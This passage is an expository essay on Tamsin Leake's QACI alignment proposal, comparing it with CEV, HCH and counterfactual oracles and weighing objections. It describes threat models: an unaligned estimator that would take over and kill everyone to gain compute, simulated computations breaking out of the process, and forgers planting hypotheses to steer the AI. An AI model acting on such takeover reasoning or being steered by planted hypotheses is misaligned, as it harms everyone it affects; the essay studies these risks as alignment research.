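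All these searches can share a background note, ξ. It might describe how to read the memory of a particular laptop from the underlying physics, so each search would only need to specify a date and a range of memory. The formula penalizes the note's complexity only once. Leake does not let the note depend on the observations, because the programs could then copy the blobs from it instead of extracting them from the world.

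The person's answer is a mathematical expression that evaluates to a function giving every available action a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the AI's goal is the weighted average of these scores over all hypotheses about which universe this is and where the question is located in it. For each location of the question, the formula rescales the weights of the possible answers to add up to 1, so a hypothesis does not lose influence because its answers are hard to find.

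Averaging scores across hypotheses can favour a different action from using only the likeliest hypothesis. Suppose the likeliest hypothesis has weight 0.4, and under it the person scores a bold action at 0.8 and a cautious one at 0.7. Under the other hypotheses, which have a total weight of 0.6, the scores are 0.1 and 0.7. The bold action scores higher under the likeliest hypothesis, but its weighted average is only 0.38, compared with 0.70 for the cautious action. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule called Rose.

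The AI outputs one action and halts. Leake suggests that the action could be a Linux command, and she expects that it would almost certainly build and launch a better AI. That successor would have to keep its goals stable and cope with being part of the world it acts on, so the first AI's designers would not have to solve those problems.

### Answers that call further intervals

A week is very little time to decide what an AI should do with the world, but the person can get more time by using QACI itself in the expression they return. If they haven't finished, they write an expression that runs the interval again with their notes as the question, and then uses the result. The person in the next interval starts from the same moment and remembers nothing of the previous attempt, so they have only the notes to work from. A chain of 52 week-long intervals gives a year of work, and a chain of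 5,200 gives a century. The person in each interval decides whether to continue, so the length isn't set in advance.

The notes can include software. In an early description of QACI, Leake points out that the text file could begin with a script, which the person in each interval improves and passes on. An answer can also contain an expression whose value is the output of a very long computation, and the person in the next interval receives that output as though someone had run the computation.

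A single chain of calls breaks if the person never answers in one of the intervals, in the dialogue's example because they are hit by a truck. The person can guard against this by arranging the calls in a graph. For example, they might send their notes to fifty intervals with different prompts, then pass all fifty results to another interval, where the person discards any that make no sense. To keep errors from building up, each answer receives the original location of the question as an input, so later calls can reuse it instead of searching for the file again.

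This is why Leake thinks of QACI as an implementation of CEV. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* has a heading for posts on QACI as a form of CEV or the long reflection. The person can learn more and think for longer than in real life, and hand the work over to a better process if they devise one, as Yudkowsky wanted his initial dynamic to allow.

However, QACI extrapolates one person or a small group, whereas Yudkowsky started from all of humanity. Leake replies that this is enough if the people chosen want everyone's values satisfied. She says choosing a goal then reduces to finding someone smart and reasonable who is likely to keep good values throughout. That is a more familiar problem than defining human values, but the mathematics doesn't help solve it.

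### What the formalisation leaves open

Leake and Persson believe that their version has "most critical details filled in". But for several components, such as ExpensiveHash, they state only what the component must do. They also assume a formal language for the answers without choosing one, describe the contents of the observations only loosely, and put a question mark in the definition of the rule for combining scores. The physics is a sketch, and in the dialogue Leake says she is not very confident in it.

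The formalisation's largest omission is the AI, which appears only as a function that takes a scoring of actions and returns an action it expects to score highly. No computer could calculate the scores exactly, because they depend on every possible universe and every possible program. Leake's earlier *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledged this and proposed approximating them with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

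Like Christiano, she is hopeful because people can make such guesses too. Her example in the dialogue is whether a boy in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Computing the answer from the beginning of the universe would be infeasible, but anyone who knows the boy can make a reasonable guess. This makes it plausible that a capable AI could estimate a score, but it gives less reason to think that the AI could reliably distinguish two elaborate plans that the person would judge only after centuries of imagined work.

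The AI must also be safe while it is estimating. Leake says that it does not care about the world and that, if it could, it would take over and kill everyone to get more computing power. Its builders have to isolate it so that the action it returns is its only useful influence on the outside world. Leake considers research on how to build such an AI too dangerous to publish, and asks people with ideas about it to contact her privately.

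### After the 2023 posts

The dialogue and the formalisation, both from June 2023, seem to be the last full statement of QACI that Orthogonal published. Leake later commented that she might soon post "QACI 2", which would identify the person as whatever is interacting with the AI's computer, without needing a random file as a beacon. It seems never to have appeared as a separate post. In another comment, she described QACI 2 as earlier work superseded by a different idea, the epistemic state prior (ESP).

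Leake introduced ESP in *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* in the second half of 2024. She had come to see harmful hypotheses in simplicity priors as a central problem for this kind of goal. ESP therefore describes a person by the probabilities they would give to various statements, whereas QACI relies on short programs. The beliefs should be fairly coherent but not perfectly so, since a perfectly coherent person would be certain of every mathematical truth. The person can also add claims about themselves. Leake, for example, claims that she would repeat a text word for word with probability 0.9 if someone in the loop asked her to.

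The design keeps QACI's central device, a loop in which a past version of the user works on a text and passes it on until one version marks it as finished. The mathematics is much less complete, and Leake calls it "mostly pseudomath". Orthogonal's donation page, still online in March 2026, calls QACI the group's "foremost agenda", but Leake wrote that text for the 2023 launch.

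## Where QACI and the earlier proposals part

QACI shares something with each of the earlier proposals, but only QACI finds its person by searching the world for a file.

| Proposal | Who deliberates | What picks them out | What they can do | How the AI uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEV | All living humans | Left open | Learn more, think better, grow up together | Acts where their wishes agree |
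| Christiano's 2012 goal | One volunteer | The shortest program that explains recordings of them | Use an unlimited computer for any length of time | Maximises the number they output |
| HCH | Many copies of one person | A model that imitates them | Think briefly and question other copies | Learns to give the same answers |
| Counterfactual oracle | Real people, if the question needs them | They are present when an erasure happens | Whatever they can finish in the time allowed | Earns reward for predicting the outcome |
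| QACI | One person or a small group | A file on a real computer | Write for a week and call further intervals | Takes the action with the best average score |

Much of the direct comparison comes from a LessWrong exchange between Leake and Cleo Nardo, who posted a rough account of QACI hoping Leake would correct it.

### Finding the person

Nardo's account began with a trustworthy person who holds a rock engraved with a 2,048-bit secret key. Leake lengthened the key to about a gigabyte. In the counterfactual, a message replaces the key, and 2,048 bits would hold only 256 characters.

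One reader wanted Orthogonal to try its methods on an easier goal first, such as an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Orthogonal replied that this goal is harder than alignment, because the designers would have to define a diamond in terms that still work after the AI has revised its understanding of physics. A string of bits stays the same under any physics, so Orthogonal would rather point to data and let a person supply the values. The drawback is that QACI would pursue whatever that person wanted, and would produce a diamond maximiser if they wanted diamonds.

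This argument holds for the string but less well for the file, which is a pattern of charges in a particular machine. QACI still has to extract the bits from that physical pattern, and it relies on its search over programs to do so.

QACI's use of a file avoids Christiano's worry that the simplest explanation of a person might be a description of the whole universe. QACI needs such a description, because it leaves the person in their own room and changes only the file.

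Another option, suggested by a commenter, is to use a trained model's own concepts to identify QACI from an informal description in English. Leake considered a version in which a superintelligence obeys a weaker AI that has read such a description. She thinks this either leaves the superintelligence too much room for interpretation or requires it to be *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and doesn't work around its instructions. She says that anyone who could build a corrigible superintelligence might as well have it assist a human directly and ignore QACI, at least at first.

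### Who arranges the thinking

Nardo asked whether QACI was just Christiano's amplification and distillation, and why Leake didn't use strong HCH. Leake answered that she did not know how to design an amplification scheme and preferred to leave that to the person in the interval, who would have as long as they liked to work one out. She also said she had "bounced off" explanations of Christiano's method, so her answer gives a reason to postpone the choice but no argument against HCH.

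The simplest arrangement the person can choose is a chain. A thousand one-week intervals in a row amount to about 19 years of work. An HCH tree with three levels of subquestions below the top, in which each copy above the bottom level asks ten questions, contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies. If each works for a week, together they do about 21 years of work.

The chain and the tree take similar amounts of labour but suit different problems. In the chain, someone in week 600 can discover that an assumption from week 3 was wrong, and everyone afterwards can work from the correction. In the tree, no line of thought passes through more than four copies, which is fine for checking a thousand repair records but poor for one long argument.

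The drawback is that the chain's only memory is the file. If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of garbling a given finding, a finding from week 1 has only about a 37% chance of surviving the next 999 rewrites. A finding from the bottom of the tree is copied only three more times, so it has a 99.7% chance of surviving. People in the chain can keep the original notes in the file, but the last person has only one week to read 19 years of notes.

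QACI and HCH can each imitate the other's structure. A person in QACI can call ten intervals at once and an eleventh to combine the results, while a copy in a deep enough HCH tree can pass its notes down as a question and repeat the answer that comes back. The proposals differ mainly in when someone has to settle the design. Christiano's trainers have to settle it before they start, because they approximate the tree with real people and models, while Leake can settle it later because her intervals exist only in the mathematics.

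She also thinks that real rounds of improvement would take too long, since someone else might build a lethal AI in the meantime. Every interval in QACI starts in the same past week, so the person can use more intervals without giving rivals more time.

Leaving so much to the person is also risky. Their answers can include computations that no real computer could finish, and Adele Lopez asked what would stop one of these from hacking its way out and taking over the process. Leake, in *All of Tamsin Leake's Comments + Replies*, answered that nothing fundamental would, so the person has to be careful. They could avoid such computations, or wait until they had proofs that the ones they ran were safe. Lopez replied that this seemed like a big part of solving alignment. Christiano's simulated person has the same problem, but a small HCH tree avoids it because its members can only consult one another.

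### Counterfactuals that happen and counterfactuals that don't

Armstrong's erasures really happen, and each one produces a score, so an oracle that misjudges what a group of researchers would write can learn from its mistake. In QACI, nobody actually sends the person the counterfactual message, so no later event can show the AI that it guessed their answer wrongly. QACI gives up this feedback to be able to ask for centuries of work.

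The two designs also prevent manipulation differently. The oracle has no reason to influence its readers, while the AI in QACI may have a reason to influence the person but has no opportunity to do so.

One open problem Leake lists is that someone could launch a dangerous AI during the imagined week, while the person is still writing.

Fewer people are suitable for QACI because the person also has to cope with learning, from a message in the QACI file, that they exist only in an AI's hypothesis. Researchers in an erased episode don't face this, because they are living their ordinary lives. A character in Leake's dialogue asks whether the discovery might drive the person mad, and another replies that some people, including herself, understand the idea well enough to act correctly anyway.

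### One person or everyone

Leake expects a reasonable person to pass the decision on. In her dialogue, such a person would ask for people to be able to reflect on their own values and choose which to keep, rather than for everyone to be made to watch the most popular television show of 2023.

One objection is that idealists often change once they have power. Leake answers that the person can use the process to design a better one that is more likely to preserve or recover their original values. She accepts that many people would fail at this, but says only one person or group needs to succeed.

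A recent debate bears on how carefully she would have to choose. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that the great majority of people would create a good future if they had everything they wanted and could become wiser. He thinks that much of dictators' cruelty comes from what they must do to stay in power. A vengeful ruler might torture his existing enemies forever, but he would have to create vast numbers of new victims to outweigh the good in a future that fills the cosmos. Habryka is more than 90% confident that Putin would not do this.

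Some commenters disagreed. One argued that many people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that a selfish ruler might leave most of the universe unused and keep a small population at his mercy, so there would be no vast good to outweigh the terror. Habryka replied that most people want children who will have children of their own, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos.

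A reply on LessWrong, *many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), claims that the outcome can depend on the order in which someone gains their new powers. For example, if Hitler learned economics and psychology first, he might see that he had blamed Jews for things they did not cause. But if he learned to modify himself first, he might make his hatred permanent before finding this out. The post's guess for the share of people who would go on hurting others even when they had nothing left to fear is wide, between 5% and 50%, because the author had no data.

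One commenter answered that CEV already deals with the problem of order, because cases where the order of learning changes the result count as spread, and the AI acts only where the possibilities agree. QACI has no such rule and uses whichever path the person happens to take within each hypothesis about the world. The person could run several chains, learn things in a different order in each, and compare the results, but only if they think of doing so.

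Even if Habryka is right, his claim is too weak for Leake's purposes. He only requires a future better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values, whereas she needs a person who would give everyone else's values a fair share. She would choose that person carefully, so estimates about people in general may not apply to them, but nobody has observed how a person's values change over centuries of reflection. QACI also allows a small group, which seems safer. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* points out that members who care about others would ask for a good future for everyone, and the indifferent ones might not object if they were left alone.

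Her reply also doesn't address one of Yudkowsky's reasons for including all of humanity, which was to give people less cause to fight over who programs the AI. Under QACI, they could fight over who receives the file. They could also fight over who serves as the human in HCH or as the volunteer in Christiano's proposal.

### Hypotheses planted by someone else

A simplicity prior gives some weight to every short program, and some short programs describe entire universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes and realise that people elsewhere were about to rely on such a prior to direct a powerful AI. They could then put a forged question and answer where a very short program would find them. The true file sits on one computer on one planet, so the program that locates it may be longer. If it is, the prior gives the forgery more weight, and the AI takes its instructions from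 the forgers.

They would need to know what was in the random file, which they might learn by simulating our universe. Leake also worries that, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, they could generate possible files by brute force across different branches. She would like somebody who knows more physics to check whether this works.

Christiano's 2012 goal is vulnerable for the same reason. A program that simulates such beings could match every recording of the volunteer, then output whatever number the beings preferred.

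Leake worries less about accidental errors, where the search lands on the wrong data at random, than about forgeries. She hopes the effects of accidental errors will be small compared with those of the correct answers. Forgers would all push towards what they want, so their influence would not cancel out.

Nardo asked what would happen if hostile hypotheses had 5% of the weight. Suppose the AI is choosing between two actions:

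| Action | Score in benign worlds (95%) | Score in hostile worlds (5%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5700 |
| B | 0.55 | 1 | 0.5725 |

B wins, although the benign worlds prefer A. But even with the most extreme scores, the forgers can make B win only if A's lead in the benign worlds is less than about 0.053 (0.05 / 0.95). They could not get the AI to choose a catastrophe that the benign worlds score at 0.1. They could get it to choose a catastrophe if the person had scored everything between 0.50 and 0.54, so the protection depends on the person using the whole scale.

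Nardo suggested that the AI should instead pick one hypothesis at random, according to the weights, and do what is best under that one. This gives a 95% chance that the forgers have no influence and a 5% chance that they have complete control. Nardo suspected that this was safer but wasn't sure. The two methods differ little by the benign worlds' scores. Averaging can lower the score by up to 0.053 every time, while sampling lowers it by at most 0.05 on average, with the whole loss falling in the 5% of cases where the forgers have control. Averaging is preferable if a lost future is worse than those scores suggest.

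Leake's alternative is Rose, a bargaining rule designed to resist threats. It treats the scoring functions as parties to a negotiation, so that none gains by threatening to bring about outcomes that the others score badly. Leake and Persson have not settled on it. A bargain would still give the forgers something, unless the rule could distinguish them from legitimate parties.

Leake has also considered giving each scoring function a fixed number of votes, or giving extreme scores less weight. If each function had to scale its scores to run from 0 to 1, A would beat B by 0.95 to 0.05 in the example above. But with thousands of possible actions, the disasters would take up the bottom of the scale, and A and B might again be close together at the top.

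A stricter rule would forbid any action that some hypothesis rejects. In the discussion of *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, Leake objects that nearly every reasonable action will be rejected by some hypothesis, so the AI might never act. She prefers a prior built from a person's own beliefs. One commenter asks what would happen to that prior if the person made a serious, unnoticed mistake.

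### Answers that refer to themselves

Nardo doubts that anyone can properly define answers that call QACI again. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The same limit applies to QACI, because its definition includes a rule for evaluating every expression in the answer language, and no expression in that language can define that rule.

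Nardo imagines a person who always writes "1 minus QACI's answer to this question". If the answer must be 0 or 1, the expression always gives the other value. If fractions are allowed, ½ works, since ½ equals 1 − ½. But the person could instead write "1 if QACI's answer is below ½, otherwise 0", and no number satisfies that.

A fixed depth removes the ambiguity in HCH, and a similar fix works here. The designers can number the levels and let an expression at level 5 call only level 4 or below, so that no expression refers to its own value. They would have to set a maximum in advance, which Leake wanted to avoid, but a trillion levels of a week each should be enough. Nardo suggests continuing the numbering through the infinite ordinals, which would remove any finite limit. Each ordinal would give a different QACI, so the designers would still have to pick one.

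QACI could also allow random answers, as Nardo's version of the mathematics does. Answering 0 or 1 with equal probability would then be a consistent solution to Nardo's first expression. But an expression that just repeats QACI's answer would have many solutions, so allowing random answers brings back the ambiguity of HCH. Numbered levels seem better, and with them QACI would lose little except its unlimited length.

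### Whether a weaker AI could use it

Nardo also asked why the person should write a scoring function. The AI could instead use the interval to ask how good one particular plan is, or what to do in one particular situation, and the person would have only that to think about. Leake thinks a scoring function can express anything the person wants. If having an AI maximise anything about the world turns out to be a mistake, the person can give the highest scores to actions that build a corrigible assistant, which would then help people find a better scheme.

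A reader of Leake's dialogue complained that QACI demands so much of the AI that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent for the proposal to work at all. The reader wanted a system whose abilities people could increase gradually, just enough to remove the immediate danger. An AI slightly more capable than people could remove that danger directly, whereas Leake expects hers to begin by designing a better AI.

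Orthogonal had already answered a similar comment. QACI originally scored whole worlds, but the later version scores actions, which lets a weaker AI choose a more modest action. Such an AI might write a textbook from the future or readable advice on how to end the period of greatest risk.

This makes the output easier to produce, and people could examine written advice before following it, but the scores are no easier to estimate. To choose between two plausible pieces of advice, the AI still has to predict which one the person would prefer after their imagined work, and a weak AI may be unable to. The older question-and-answer schemes work better when the AI is weak. People can build a two-level HCH tree from existing language models and read its answers, and an oracle that forecasts share prices badly still gets a score it can learn from.
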